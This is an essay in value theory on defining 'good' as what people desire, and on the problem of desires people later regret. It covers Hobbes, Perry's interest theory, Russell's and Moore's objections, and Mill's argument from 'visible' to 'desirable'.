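# Defining "Good" as What People Desire, and the Problem of Desires People Would Regret

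## What it means to define the good by human desire

Some philosophers define "good" in terms of desire, so that a thing is good if, and because, someone desires it. The proposal belongs to value theory, the part of philosophy about what goodness is and which things have it. Most supporters apply it to well-being, meaning how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Its main rivals there are hedonism, which holds that only pleasure benefits anyone, and theories that list goods, such as knowledge or friendship, that benefit people whether or not they want them.

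Defining the good as what people desire runs into trouble when they desire something they will regret. Suppose a man at a party wants a third drink. If he has it, he will sleep badly, wake with a headache and spend in bed a Saturday he had promised to his daughter. On the simplest reading of the definition, the drink is good because he wants it, yet the next morning he will wish he hadn't had it and deny that it was good. A defender of the definition might answer that the drink was good and only its effects were bad, or that his desire never counted because he had not pictured the next morning. These answers belong to different theories, and the choice between them matters in many other cases.

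### Hobbes's formula and its appeal

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave the best-known early statement of this definition in 1651, in *Of the Interior Beginnings of Voluntary Motions, Commonly Called the Passions*, the sixth chapter of *Leviathan*. He wrote that whatever a man desires, "that is it which he for his part calleth good", and that whatever he hates he calls evil. Hobbes thought of desire as the small motions in the body toward a thing that come before visible movements such as walking or reaching. Because bodies keep changing, the same object will not always attract the same man, and there is hardly anything that all men want. Hobbes concluded that "good" and "evil" always refer to the person using them, and that no common rule can be found in the objects themselves. Where people need a common rule, they have to take it from a person, either the sovereign or a judge whom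 they agree to obey.

Hobbes's formula describes only what a man calls good, and people can call things by the wrong name. To turn it into a definition of goodness, one has to add that what he desires really is good, at least for him. This is a small addition, because Hobbes denies that anything is good absolutely, which leaves no other standard by which the man could be mistaken. Baruch Spinoza wrote something similar in 1677, that people judge a thing good because they desire it rather than desire it because they judge it good. According to Chris Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2016), the idea became established only in the twentieth century, perhaps most firmly among economists. The economist John Harsanyi, for example, held that the ultimate test of what is good for someone is that person's own wants and preferences.

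Part of the definition's appeal is to naturalists, who think that reality contains nothing beyond what observation and science can in principle establish. Goodness is hard to fit into that view, but desires fit easily because psychology needs them anyway. David Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, defended a definition on which values are, roughly, whatever people would tend to value under ideal conditions, and remarked that it "needs nothing extra before it can deliver the values". Definitions like this, which explain a value word by facts that observation or science can establish, are called naturalistic.

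The proposal also explains why people are motivated by what is good for them. It would be strange if something were good for a woman but never appealed to her, however well she understood it. Heathwood quotes the philosopher Peter Railton's principle that what is valuable for a person must connect with what that person would find attractive, "at least if he were rational and aware". If being good for her is the same as being desired by her, this connection is guaranteed. But Railton's proviso supports a definition by what people would want if they knew more at least as well as it supports Hobbes's definition by what they want now.

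Another reason to define the good by desire is the hope of checking claims about value. Pleasure is hard to compare between people because it is inside their heads, whereas choices can be observed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, desire theories historically became dominant for this reason, as economists began to treat well-being as the satisfaction of preferences, which they could infer from choices, rank, and price in money. But the check is rough, because a choice shows what someone picked among the options as she understood them. The more a philosopher corrects people's desires for ignorance, the less there is to observe.

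### Distinctions the definition needs

Defenders of this definition usually count only intrinsic desires, which are for something for its own sake, and leave out instrumental desires, which are for something as a means to something else. Heathwood shows why with the case of a woman who wants snow in the mountains only because she has planned a ski trip. She cancels the trip, and when it snows, she gets what she wanted but it does her no good. A person can want one thing in both ways, as a father may want his child to do well for the child's sake and also because he would otherwise lose sleep. The restriction is widely accepted, but there is some reason to doubt it. A father who longs to see straight As on his son's report card may want them only as a means, yet getting them still seems good for him.

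Desire is also different from preference and from pleasure. On the most common account, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. A preference compares two things, such as mangoes and peaches. Given enough preferences from a minimally rational person, decision theorists can work out how strong each one is, usually by using gambles. If she ranks A above B and B above C, they offer her a choice between B for certain and a gamble that yields A with probability *p* and C otherwise. They then adjust *p* until she does not mind which she gets. On a scale where A scores 1 and C scores 0, B scores *p*. If *p* is 0.9, B is nearly as attractive to her as A.

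Pleasure is a feeling, and a person can have either pleasure or a fulfilled desire without the other. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give someone the complete experience of writing a great novel. She would enjoy it, but her desire to write a novel would be unfulfilled. Derek Parfit imagined a harmless drug that brings no pleasure but produces a strong desire for another dose every morning. The dose is always available, so the addict gets what he wants each day. On standard desire theories, a fulfilled desire counts even if the person doesn't know it has been fulfilled.

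What is good for a person also differs from what is good without qualification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) contrasts "it is good for him to talk to her" with "it is good that you came", which names no one who benefits. Hobbes's formula works far better for the good of a particular person. If Ann and Ben want the same house, getting it would be good for each of them, and there is no contradiction. Without the "for", Ann's getting the house is good because she wants it and bad because Ben does not want her to get it. Deciding whether it is good overall requires combining their desires, and Hobbes's formula contains no rule for doing so.

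Finally, defining "good" is different from listing the things that are good, as G. E. Moore insisted in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). Someone who says that pleasure and intelligence are good, or even that nothing else is, has told us what the word applies to but not what it means. Explaining what makes those things good is a third task. Even if a hedonist and a desire theorist agreed that only pleasant experiences benefit people, they would disagree about why. The hedonist would say it is because the experiences are pleasant, while the desire theorist would say it is because people want them.

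The word "because" matters in the original proposal that things are good because people desire them, since nearly everyone accepts that people tend to want what is good for them. Aristotle thought that desire follows opinion, so that a person wants to write a great novel because she thinks it worth writing. A desire theorist has to hold that the desire comes first. One can hold this about what makes a life go well without claiming that "good" means "desired", and many who reject the claim about the word can still accept the claim about lives. It is harder to accept the claim about the word and reject the one about lives, because if being good for someone simply is being desired by that person, a desire theory of well-being follows.

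### Four choices

No one can apply the definition "good is what people desire" until it specifies whose desires count, which of their desires count, at what time, and how well informed those people must be.

A definition of good by desire has to specify whose desires count. Hobbes chose those of whoever is speaking. Ann's own desires are the obvious choice for defining what is good for Ann, but there is no obvious choice for defining what is good without qualification. Almost anything is good if one person's desire is enough, including the ruin that somebody wishes on a neighbour, and almost nothing is good if everyone must share the desire. Lewis wrote his definition in terms of what "we" would value, and listed "Who are 'we'?" among the questions he had to answer.

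Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, lists many restrictions that philosophers have proposed on which desires count. Some count only desires about oneself, or only desires about one's life as a whole; others exclude moral desires, or desires that are not autonomous. By contrast, the American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry built a broad theory on "interest", his word for any attitude of favour or disfavour. Most of the restrictions are meant to handle an awkward case in which you and a friend both crave the last slice of pizza, and you insist that your friend take it because that seems the decent thing to do. You did what you most wanted, so a simple desire theory implies that this was the best outcome for you, even though you made a small sacrifice.

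Heathwood himself answers that "want" has two senses. In the behavioural sense, a person wants a thing if she is disposed to try to get it. In the other sense, she wants it if it genuinely attracts her, and Heathwood holds that only this attraction bears on well-being. A smoker who is giving up may spend a miserable month doing what he most wants in the behavioural sense, because cigarettes are still what attract him. This seems right about the smoker, but it weakens the claim that desire theories are easy to check, since an observer would only see him choosing to abstain.

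Time matters because desires change. The man at the party wants the drink at midnight and regrets it at ten. If only present desires count, then at midnight his later regret is irrelevant. If we instead add up every desire in a life, Parfit's drug is a benefit, since it creates thousands of extra desires and satisfies them all. Some philosophers therefore give priority to desires about the shape of a whole life, such as most people's desire not to live as addicts, however reliable the supply. Theories must also say whether a desire has to last until its object arrives. Suppose someone wants fame today and gets it tomorrow, after she has stopped caring. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, holds that she has not got what she wanted, because the desire must still be there when its object arrives. The condition in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* is stricter,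 since the person must also be aware at that moment that she has the thing and that she wants it.

The last choice is how much information to assume the person has. Heathwood describes someone who badly wants a slice of cherry pie and does not know that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. Counting only intrinsic desires does not exclude this one, because he wants the slice for its own sake. Ignorance can also be a problem when the person has no false beliefs. The *Well-Being* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan who grew up in a monastery and can now stay on as a monk or leave to become a cook or a gardener. He stays because he has no idea what those other lives are like, though he might well have been better off outside. Philosophers who correct for ignorance normally supply only non-evaluative facts, such as what cherries will do to the first man's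 throat. If they also told him that the pie was bad for him, they would be using the notion they had set out to define.

### The two main views

The actual-desire view is that what is good for a person is what the person in fact desires, without correction. The version Heathwood defends counts all of a person's own intrinsic desires, however well or badly informed the person is, but requires the desire and its object to coincide in time. The value of a life is the total intensity of its satisfied desires minus the total intensity of its frustrated ones.

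Suppose the man's wish for the drink has strength 3, and his wishes for the next day, which the hangover would frustrate, have a combined strength of 8. Drinking then comes to 3 − 8 = −5, and stopping comes to −3 + 8 = 5. So the drink is good in itself but bad for him all things considered, and we can reach this conclusion on the actual-desire view without appealing to what he would want if he knew better. But if those wishes had a combined strength of only 2, drinking would come to 1 and stopping to −1, and the view would give no basis for telling him that he ought to have cared more about spending Saturday with his daughter.

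The informed-desire view holds that a person's good is what the person would desire, or want to desire, with full and vivid information. The information must be vivid because someone like the man at the party may know what a hangover is and still not be moved by that knowledge at midnight. Henry Sidgwick gave an early formulation in *Methods of Ethics*, in which the person has a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual", of what getting the thing would be like. John Rawls extended the idea over time, identifying a person's good with the plan of life he would choose after reviewing how each plan would turn out. Since nobody has full information, no one has ever observed the desires in question, and no one can prove that even the man with the allergy would stop wanting his pie.

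However a philosopher makes these four choices, three questions remain. The first is whether the definition can be true, since Moore argued that no definition of "good" can be. The second is what it implies about desires that people would regret, if acting on them sometimes gets people what they want. The third is whether it can guide a person still deciding what to want, or an official choosing for thousands of people who want different things.

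## How Perry built a theory of value on desire

Hobbes stated his definition in a few sentences and did not address most of its difficulties. Ralph Barton Perry worked on the same idea for forty years and produced the most complete version of it, including an account of what desire is, standards for ranking the things people desire, and replies to his critics. He read an outline, *The Definition of Value*, to the American Philosophical Association in December 1914. In the preface to *General Theory of Value* (1926), he promised a sequel called *Realms of Value*, which came out in 1954. The sociologist Ellsworth Faris read the 1926 book twice for his *Review of General Theory of Value by Ralph Barton Perry* and said it had something on every aspect of philosophy, sociology and psychology.

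### Value as the object of an interest

According to Perry's *The Definition of Value in Terms of Interest* (1954), the opening chapter of *Realms of Value*, anything has value when it is the object of any interest. Peace is valuable because people care about it, whether for itself or for its effects. Interests include disfavour as well as favour, so a thing that people hate or fear has negative value, and a thing that leaves everyone indifferent has none. Attention alone is not an interest, since someone who turns her head at a sudden noise is not yet for or against it. Interests are also not limited to self-interest, so a nurse's concern for her patient's recovery is as much an interest as her concern for her wages.

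Perry is proposing a definition of "value", not reporting what people already mean by the word. He thinks they mean too many things by it, so a philosopher has to pick one of the meanings or make a new one. Some choices would still be bad, such as defining "value" as a purple cow. A good definition should fit existing usage reasonably well and should not be circular or contradictory. Above all, it should help describe the facts of human life, so that one vocabulary serves for morality, law, economics and art. Perry therefore calls his definition a hypothesis, which is partly why Moore's claim that good is indefinable did not trouble him much.

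Perry argued by elimination that interest is the common factor in value. Faris teased him for listing four ways in which value and interest could be related, rejecting three, and declaring for the fourth. The 1914 paper also argues by elimination, but gives arguments that readers can check. Some people take being good to mean being fit for something, as in "good for". The bodies in a gravitational system fit one another's motions very well, yet Perry doubts that anyone would call this value if no one were there to admire it or want anything from it. Others take being good to mean being a fine specimen of a kind, but the worst specimen of a man may be a perfect specimen of a drunkard. Pleasure is too narrow, because people also try to get and keep other things, sometimes even pain. Perry argues that the examples in each case persuade us only because somebody likes or wants the thing. He has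 not shown that no other candidate could do better, though his rivals' examples do seem to depend on interest as he says.

### Expectation and the chance of error

Perry needs a second definition, because the first is only as clear as the word "interest". He defines an interest as "a train of events determined by expectation of its outcome". For example, a woman with insomnia takes a drug because she expects it to make her sleep. *The Object of Interest*, a later chapter of *Realms of Value*, contrasts a plant that grows toward the sun with a person who worships the sun. Sunlight causes the plant's growth directly. The worshipper has an idea of the sun and acts in ways he believes will win its help, so only he has an interest in Perry's sense.

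Expectations can be wrong, so every interest can be wrong too. The woman's drug may be useless, or she may have picked up the wrong bottle. Perry calls what she is after a "problematic object", meaning that it may or may not come about and that her interest has to make sense either way. The risk of error is smaller for a person enjoying a landscape, who expects only that the next moment will be like this one, than for a person with a distant ambition, who relies on a long chain of beliefs about causes, any of which may be false. Even a simple perception carries some risk, since a man who loves his mother has to identify someone as his mother, and he may be mistaken.

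People can also get exactly what they expected and find that they no longer care for it. In *Gradation, Integration, and Mutation*, Perry says that wealth, power and security may lose their attraction once people have them, and he calls this one of the main causes of human disillusionment. He does not treat such cases as exceptions to his definition, because it never made value depend on how things turn out. In 1914 he had placed value in the fulfilment of an interest. By 1954 he held that a thing has value if it is the object of an interest, and he accepted that a house has value for its builder's purpose only while it is unfinished. After that, its value depends on a new interest, such as a family's wish to live there.

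In these terms, the third drink at the party has value at midnight and the headache has negative value in the morning, but the man's regret is harder to classify. Nothing he does on Saturday can change what he drank on Friday, so his wish that he had stopped is not obviously "determined by expectation of its outcome". Perry's definition fits aims and enjoyments well, but not attitudes to the past such as regret, which it fits awkwardly.

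### Why a mistaken interest still counts

Perry holds that an interest based on a false belief still gives its object value, not just the appearance of value. In *Modes of Interest* he recalls the "false armistice" of 1918, when people celebrated the end of the war because of a false rumour. It was still true that they rejoiced. Perry separates the judgment that an interest exists from the judgment the interest rests on, and makes value depend only on whether the interest exists.

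Perry argues for this in the 1914 paper. Someone may admire a statue because he thinks it is marble, or a piece of lace because he thinks it is handmade, and stop liking it when he learns that the statue is plaster or that the lace came from a machine. Perry agrees that it would have been better if the beliefs had been true, and asks what "better" means here. A liking based on true beliefs is likely to last longer, because no discovery threatens it. It also tends to bring other goods. A man who wants some medicine because he correctly believes it will cure his cold gets two things he wants, the medicine and the cure. The well-founded value is therefore larger, and Perry infers that the ill-founded value must be the same sort of thing in a smaller amount.

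The argument is weaker than it looks, because true beliefs protect a liking only from the discovery of a mistake, and many people never discover theirs. An admirer who dies still holding his false belief about the lace has liked it for as long as he would have if the belief were true. The medicine is a worse example, since the man wants it only as a means. Most desire theorists count only intrinsic desires, so they would say he gets one good if the medicine works and none if it doesn't. Perry counts two goods in the first case and one in the second because he gives value to means as well as ends, though he says that means get their value from ends. This commits him to saying that a useless medicine has some value for as long as the patient believes in it.

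Perry has a better case when he denies that enlightenment, meaning freedom from error and knowledge of whatever is relevant, is the only standard for criticising an interest. He argues that there are many goods, and that people who do harm often know very well what they want and how to get it: "The wolf is not less intelligent than the sheep". He associates the opposite view with Socrates and, more recently, the pragmatists, and says it would be correct if there were only one good and people differed only in how clearly they saw it and how well they judged the means to it. If Perry is right, correcting people's desires with full information, as the informed-desire view proposes, would leave many of the worst desires unchanged.

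### Seven standards for ranking values

If every interest confers value, almost everything has some value, and the practical problem is choosing among valuable things. Perry names seven standards for ranking one value above another. All seven measure interest, and they differ in how widely they apply.

| Standard | What it measures | What it can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Which object a person with a given interest ranks higher | Different objects of one interest |
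| Intensity | How keenly the person feels the interest | Different objects of one interest |
| Strength | Which interest prevails when several compete for one person's energy | Different interests of one person |
| Duration | How long or how often an interest occurs | Any interests of any people |
| Number | How many interests there are | Any interests of any people |
| Enlightenment | How free an interest is from error, and how well informed | Any interests of any people |
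| Inclusiveness | Whether one set of interests contains another | A whole and its parts |

Preference is the clearest case. If a lover of painting puts Titian above Picasso and other art lovers agree, we can say that people widely prefer Titian, provided we are sure that they are all ranking the pictures as paintings and not as a collector would. Intensity rises and falls, so food is worth more to someone when she is hungry. Strength means precedence in the competition for one person's limited energy, so it makes no sense to say that Ann's wish is stronger than Ben's, but one can say that the wish for drink tends to take precedence over Ann's other wishes and not over Ben's. Strength does not mean physical force, because then an elephant's weakest interest would outrank any human being's strongest.

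Duration and number apply across people because time and number are the same for everyone. When bombs fall on a whole city, there is more suffering than when they hit one person, because more people suffer, but it does not follow that anyone suffers more intensely. Longer is also not always better. A long pursuit usually brings delays and defeats, which Perry subtracts from its value, and a longer life is worse for someone who hates being alive.

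Perry says these measures cannot be multiplied together to get one total. The length, width and height of a box can be multiplied because they share a unit, but intensity and duration have no common unit. Suppose a woman's interest in music reaches intensity 4 during a two-hour concert and intensity 2 during five hours of records at home. The products are 8 and 10, so listening at home ranks higher. But the intensity figures show only that her interest was stronger at the concert, and 9 would show this as well as 4 does. With 9 in place of 4, the concert ranks higher, by 18 to 10. If one person went to the concert and another played the records, even the order of the intensities would be unknown. According to Perry, any fixed rate of exchange between intensity and duration would either be arbitrary or bring in some further interest from outside, as when the judges of a contest decide how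 many points to give for each merit.

Inclusiveness avoids this problem because it does not require converting one measure into another. If one set of interests contains everything in another set plus something more, it is greater, however one measures intensity or anything else. Perry overstates this when he says that the whole exceeds the part "in all respects". Adding a brief interest to a lasting one does not make the lasting one last longer, and adding an ignorant interest to a well-informed one does not make the pair better informed. But the whole keeps whatever the part had, which is enough to rank it higher if people want what is added.

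### One drink, two people and three interests

The party is a small example, with three interests at stake: the man's wish for the drink (D), his wish for a clear head on Saturday (C), and his daughter's wish for the day out he promised her (O). Drinking now fulfils only D, while stopping and going home fulfils both C and O.

Number favours stopping, by two interests to one. Duration does too, if his daughter has looked forward to Saturday all week and his craving is an hour old. So does enlightenment, if he wants the drink partly because he falsely expects to wake up fine. His craving may still be the strongest of his own interests at midnight, but we cannot use strength to compare D with O, because they belong to different people. Inclusiveness does not rank D against the pair C and O, since neither contains the other. Three standards therefore favour stopping, strength may favour the drink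 as far as it applies, and Perry has no way to combine them into a total that would settle the matter. Heathwood's version of the actual-desire view does give a total, because it adds and subtracts the intensities of desires, which Perry thinks we cannot do.

If the same friends will meet again on Saturday night, and the man would be just as happy to have his drink then, waiting fulfils D, C and O together. This set contains both of the other sets, so it ranks above them by inclusiveness, without any numbers.

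Perry builds his whole account of morality on such solutions. In *The Meaning of Morality* he describes morality as the effort to harmonise conflicting interests so that each can flourish. Within one person this takes reflection, which produces schedules, limits and substitutions. Between two people it also takes benevolence, so that the father cares about his daughter's wish for its own sake, not just because she will sulk. Perry admits that people sometimes fail to find a harmonious arrangement, and that the conflict then has no moral solution.

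Even when the search succeeds, the more inclusive plan has altered one of the interests it is supposed to include, because a wish for a drink tonight is not quite the same as a wish for a drink on Saturday. Perry allows such adjustments as long as the interests keep their identity, but he gives no test for when they do. If the man wanted that drink at that moment, waiting leaves his wish unfulfilled, and we are again comparing sets of interests that do not contain one another. The difficulty grows with the number of people, and adding up preferences across a society raises further problems.

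### The addict's drug

Critics said the definition was circular. Most people doubt that a drug is good just because an addict craves it, usually because they think the craving itself is bad. It seems to follow that a thing is good only when it is the object of a good interest, which would put "good" in its own definition.

Perry replies that the craving does make the drug good in one respect. But a craving can itself be the object of other interests, such as the addict's wish to be healthy, and it is bad in relation to these. The same definition accounts for both the value of the drug and the value of the craving. Since the definition requires only some interest, good or bad, Perry can use it to identify good objects without first identifying good interests, so his reply succeeds against the charge of circularity.

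It leaves open why the badness of the craving should count for more. Perry says that calling the craving bad takes "the higher ground of health or morals", and by his own theory "higher" can only mean ranking better on one of the seven standards. That standard is probably inclusiveness, because almost everything else the addict wants depends on his health. This works for an addict who still wants other things, but if the craving has driven out all his other concerns, no interest of his own makes it bad. His family's interests may, but then their good counts against the drug and conflicts with his.

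### Contradiction and relativism

Perry replies that the drug can be both good and bad without contradiction, just as the house can when Ann and Ben both want it. Once we say whose interest we mean, the two statements are compatible, even if the interests conflict. Similarly, a shelf can be above the table and below the ceiling. Calling a thing good without mentioning anyone's interest is like calling the shelf "above" without mentioning the table.

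That makes value relative, which Perry accepts, though he prefers the word "relational". Being a brother is also relational, since a man must be a brother to somebody, but whether he is one is a matter of fact. Perry rejects the kind of relativism that takes every statement to mean "it seems to me at this moment", which would make any discussion pointless. His definition avoids this result because the interest that gives a thing its value need not belong to the person judging it. A statistician can correctly judge that bread is good for starving people without being hungry or even sympathetic.

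Perry departed from Hobbes, who tied "good" to the person using the word. In 1914 Perry conceded to Moore that "good" cannot mean "what I, the speaker, am interested in", since two people who used it that way would never be talking about the same thing. He thought he could keep the rest of the theory by defining "good" in terms of anyone's interest instead.

### Russell's argument from conflicting desires

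Bertrand Russell had attacked the definition a few years earlier, in *The Meaning of Good and Bad* (1910). He thinks it obvious that a man who desires another's pain desires something bad. A defender of the definition will say that the pain is good for the one who wants it and bad for the one who suffers it. Russell replies that ethics needs an impersonal sense of "good", in which a good thing is one that ought to exist on its own account. He thinks it makes no sense to say that the pain ought to exist for me but not for you. Russell concludes that "good" cannot mean "desired", because one man can desire what another loathes, but the same thing cannot be both good and not good in itself.

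Russell adds an argument from disagreement. If I call a thing good and mean only that it pleases me, and you call it bad and mean only that it displeases you, we have nothing to argue about. Your reply would be like answering "I am eating a pigeon pie" with "that is false" because you are eating nothing. Russell also observes that people do not always rank their own tastes highest. Someone may prefer bridge to poetry and still think it better to prefer poetry.

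The argument from conflicting desires does not refute Perry by itself. Someone could argue in the same way that being a brother is not a relation, because Tom either is a brother or is not, yet Ann calls him her brother and Ben denies that Tom is his. This argument wrongly assumes that Tom must be a brother in himself. Russell likewise assumes that everything is good or not good in itself, which a relational definition denies. The way people argue about good and bad is evidence for his assumption, so the case against Perry depends on whether Perry can make sense of those arguments.

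Perry can explain the bridge player's judgment of her own taste. She is using some standard other than her preference, perhaps how long the enjoyment of poetry lasts, and he insists that a critic's own taste has no special authority. He can also explain some disputes, because people may disagree about the factual question of whether anyone takes an interest in a thing. But suppose two observers of the cruel man know all such facts. They agree that he wants his victim to suffer and that the victim does not, and they still disagree about whether the suffering is good. Perry's general definition makes it good in relation to the man's interest and bad in relation to the victim's, and the observers already accept both statements. That leaves them with no more to argue about than the two people discussing the pie, even though they plainly believe they still disagree.

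In *The Interpretation of Moral Concepts*, Perry offers another sense of "good," in which a thing is morally good when the interest that makes it good is in harmony with other interests. The victim's pain fails this test no matter who is speaking, so the observers can have a real dispute, and one of them is wrong. This is as close as Perry comes to the impersonal sense that Russell wanted. But not just any interest can make a thing good in this sense, and the definition depends on choosing harmony as the moral standard. Perry concedes in *The Proof of Moral Knowledge* that this choice needs a proof, because without one, harmony would be only one standard among many, and nothing would persuade a person who had adopted another.

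So Perry shows that conflicting desires do not make the definition incoherent, which answers the part of Russell's argument that was meant as a proof. But he does not show that people who call cruelty bad mean only that it upsets a harmony of interests. He must also accept what Russell found absurd, that the cruel man's desire gives his victim's pain some value, even if the interests against it are far greater.

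## Whether the word "good" can mean "desired"

Perry was proposing a meaning for "value", so he did not have to show that people already use the word that way. Anyone who claims that "good" already means "desired" has to show that people use it that way, and many philosophers think nobody can. Such doubts go back at least to the seventeenth century. Moore made the best-known case for them, partly by attacking a short argument by John Stuart Mill.

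### Mill's argument from "visible" to "desirable"

John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, meaning for its own sake. In the fourth chapter he wrote that the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, and the only proof that a sound is audible is that people hear it. Likewise, "the sole evidence it is possible to produce" that something is desirable is that people do desire it. He concluded that happiness is desirable because each person desires her own happiness.

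Mill also had to explain why happiness is the only such thing, since people plainly want others, such as virtue and money. He answered that these can become parts of happiness. People at first want money only for what it buys. After long associating it with those purchases, some people want it for itself, and having it is then part of what makes them happy. This is a claim about psychology, and only the inference from "desired" to "desirable" bears on what "good" means.

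Moore attacked that inference in *Hedonism*, the third chapter of *Principia Ethica*. He argued that "visible" means what people can see, but "desirable" means what people ought to desire, just as "detestable" means what they ought to detest. The fact that people desire a thing shows that they can desire it, but leaves open whether they should. Moore thought that Mill had switched from one sense of "desirable" to the other. He added that Mill himself wrote of better and nobler objects of desire, which is hard to reconcile with the view that being desired is enough to make a thing good.

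Moore also argued that the definition would be useless to Mill even if it were true. If "I ought to desire this" means only "I do desire this", then Mill is telling people that they desire what they desire, which he cannot offer as advice. Charles Pigden, in *Desiring to Desire*, calls this the barren tautology argument and traces it back to Sidgwick. If "good" means "desired", then "what people desire is good" means only "what people desire is desired", which gives nobody a reason to pursue anything.

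All this assumes that Mill was offering a definition. His words also fit a more modest reading, on which he was only saying that people's desires are evidence of what is desirable. He begins the chapter by saying that answers to questions about ultimate ends cannot be proved in the ordinary sense. In the first chapter, he had allowed for a broader sense of "proof", which involves giving reasons that can lead a reasonable person to accept or reject a claim. If Mill was only talking about evidence, "desirable" can mean what Moore says it means, just as a doctor can treat a fever as evidence of infection without thinking that "infection" means "fever".

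One sentence near the end of Mill's fourth chapter fits this reading poorly, and Moore quotes it against him. Mill writes there that thinking of an object as desirable, apart from its consequences, and thinking of it as pleasant are "one and the same thing". He also held that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are two parts of one phenomenon, so he came close to a definition, though his argument works better without one.

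On the modest reading, Mill avoids the fallacy but reaches a weaker conclusion. Doctors know that fever is a sign of infection because they can check for infection in other ways. But Mill says that desire is the sole evidence of what is desirable, so he can check a desire only against other desires. The man at the party wants the drink at midnight and wishes in the morning that he had refused it. Both attitudes are evidence, and Mill has no rule for deciding which to trust. He does discount habit, which often keeps people doing something after they have stopped wanting it for itself. He says that habit creates no presumption that a thing is good in itself.

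### Moore's open question

Moore wanted an argument that would defeat every definition of "good", not just Mill's. He took a definition to be an analysis of a thing into its parts. We can define a horse by listing its parts and how they fit together, but we cannot define yellow, which has no parts and which a person has to see to know. Physicists can say which vibrations of light go with yellow, but those vibrations are not what we mean by the word. Moore thought goodness is simple in the same way. Even if people desired all good things and nothing else, being desired might only accompany goodness, as the vibrations accompany yellow.

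His argument comes from *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*. Following Pigden's reconstruction, it runs like this for "desired":

1. Anyone who understands the words can sensibly ask, "People desire this, but is it good?"
2. If two expressions mean the same, everyone who understands them can see this on reflection. That is why nobody can sensibly ask, "He is a bachelor, but is he unmarried?"
3. So "good" does not mean "desired".
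4. The meaning of a word like "good" is the property it stands for, so words with different meanings stand for different properties.
5. So being good is not the same property as being desired.

The argument works even if the answer to the question is "yes", because it requires only that a person can understand the question and wonder about the answer. It also applies to what is good for a particular person, the change that made Hobbes's formula more plausible. If Ann wants a cigarette, she or her doctor can still wonder whether it would be good for her.

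Moore then considered a definition he found more plausible, on which a thing is good if we desire to desire it. This handles the addict better, because he craves the drug but does not want to crave it, so the drug does not count as good. Ordinary pleasures no longer tempt him, but he wishes they did, so they do count as good. Pigden points out that Russell had proposed this definition in 1897, in a paper to the Apostles, a secret discussion society at Cambridge. Pigden thinks the secrecy explains why Moore did not say whose definition it was.

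The barren tautology argument does not touch Russell's early definition, because Russell was not urging people to pursue whatever they desire to desire. He wanted to explain why people who believe that a thing is good have a motive to pursue it. Pigden suspects that Moore devised the open question argument to deal with such definitions, though the dates leave this uncertain. Against "what we desire to desire", it runs as follows:

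1. Suppose that "A is good" means "we desire to desire A".
2. Someone can still ask, "Is it good to desire to desire A?", and this is as easy to understand as "Is A good?"
3. If the definition were correct, the question would mean, "Do we desire to desire to desire to desire A?"
4. Nobody who asks the question has anything so complicated in mind.
5. So "good" does not mean "what we desire to desire".

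Suppose a girl grows up among people who despise learning. She loves books but wishes she didn't, and wishes she cared for what her cousins care for instead. By Russell's early definition, which equates the good with what we desire to desire, the things her cousins care for are good and the books are not. She may one day wonder whether it is good to have these wishes, which is a different question from whether she desires to desire to have them.

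The weak point in Moore's argument is its appeal to what people have in mind when they use a word. Most people who call a man their uncle are not thinking "brother of a parent, or husband of a parent's sibling", yet that is roughly what the word means. The girl's case is better evidence than Moore's introspection because it shows how someone could wish to want a thing and still have reason to doubt that it was good.

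### Russell's test for definitions

By 1910 Russell had come to agree with Moore, and in *The Meaning of Good and Bad* he added a test of his own. If someone who has never met the word "pentagon" is told that it means a figure with five sides, she accepts this without comparing it with what she knows about pentagons, and learns something about a word. If she is then told that a pentagon has five angles, she learns something about the figures. Russell thought that "the good is the desired" is like the statement about angles, because we consider good things and desired things before we agree or disagree. It seems to us a claim that matters for how to live and that no dictionary could settle, so we must already know what "good" means. He also noticed that philosophers have defined "good" as what is desired, as pleasure, as conformity to nature and as obedience to God, whereas nobody has offered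 a rival definition of "pentagon".

Russell's test shows at most that nobody can prove good things and desired things to be the same by appealing to the meaning of a word. He did not claim it shows that they are different. He thought this mattered because people who are convinced that "good" means "desired" will explain away every apparent case of a bad desire, instead of examining the cases as they would if they thought the claim might be false. Examining the cases is sensible even for people who reject the test.

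There are grounds for rejecting Russell's argument. His example, "pentagon", is a new word to the person who hears it defined, whereas "good" is familiar, and people can doubt a correct definition of a familiar word. A child may be able to tell circles from ovals without having thought of a circle as all the points at one distance from a centre. When she hears this definition, she will check it against circles she knows, and she may doubt it for a while, though it is the standard one. The existence of rival definitions also proves little, since one of them might be right even though they cannot all be.

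A defender of the definition may also complain that Moore assumes what he needs to prove. If "good" does mean "desired", then the question whether a desired thing is good is not open, even if it feels open. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism*, William Frankena made a similar complaint in 1939 against Moore's talk of a "naturalistic fallacy". The complaint seems to apply to the open question as well. Moore's supporters can avoid it by claiming only that the question *seems* open to people who know the language, and that the simplest explanation is that it is open. Defenders of the definition then have to find another explanation for why the question seems open, or show that its seeming open doesn't count against the definition.

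### Definitions that are correct but not obvious

Perhaps the question seems open only because the correct definition is hard to recognise. Moore's argument requires that when two expressions mean the same, everyone who understands them can see that they do. Pigden explains that this leads to the paradox of analysis, because a correct analysis could then teach nothing to anyone who already knew the words. Moore spent much of his career analysing concepts, so he could hardly accept that. Pigden concludes that the requirement is false.

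People can use a word without knowing its definition. Suikkanen (2016), in *Naturalism in Metaethics*, observes that nobody learns the word "car" by memorising a formula about wheels and engines. A child learns to sort cars from other things, and may never become clear about the standard she uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to grammar, where fluent speakers follow rules that they might not recognise if a linguist stated them. In the same way, people might call things good according to whether someone desires them, without realising it.

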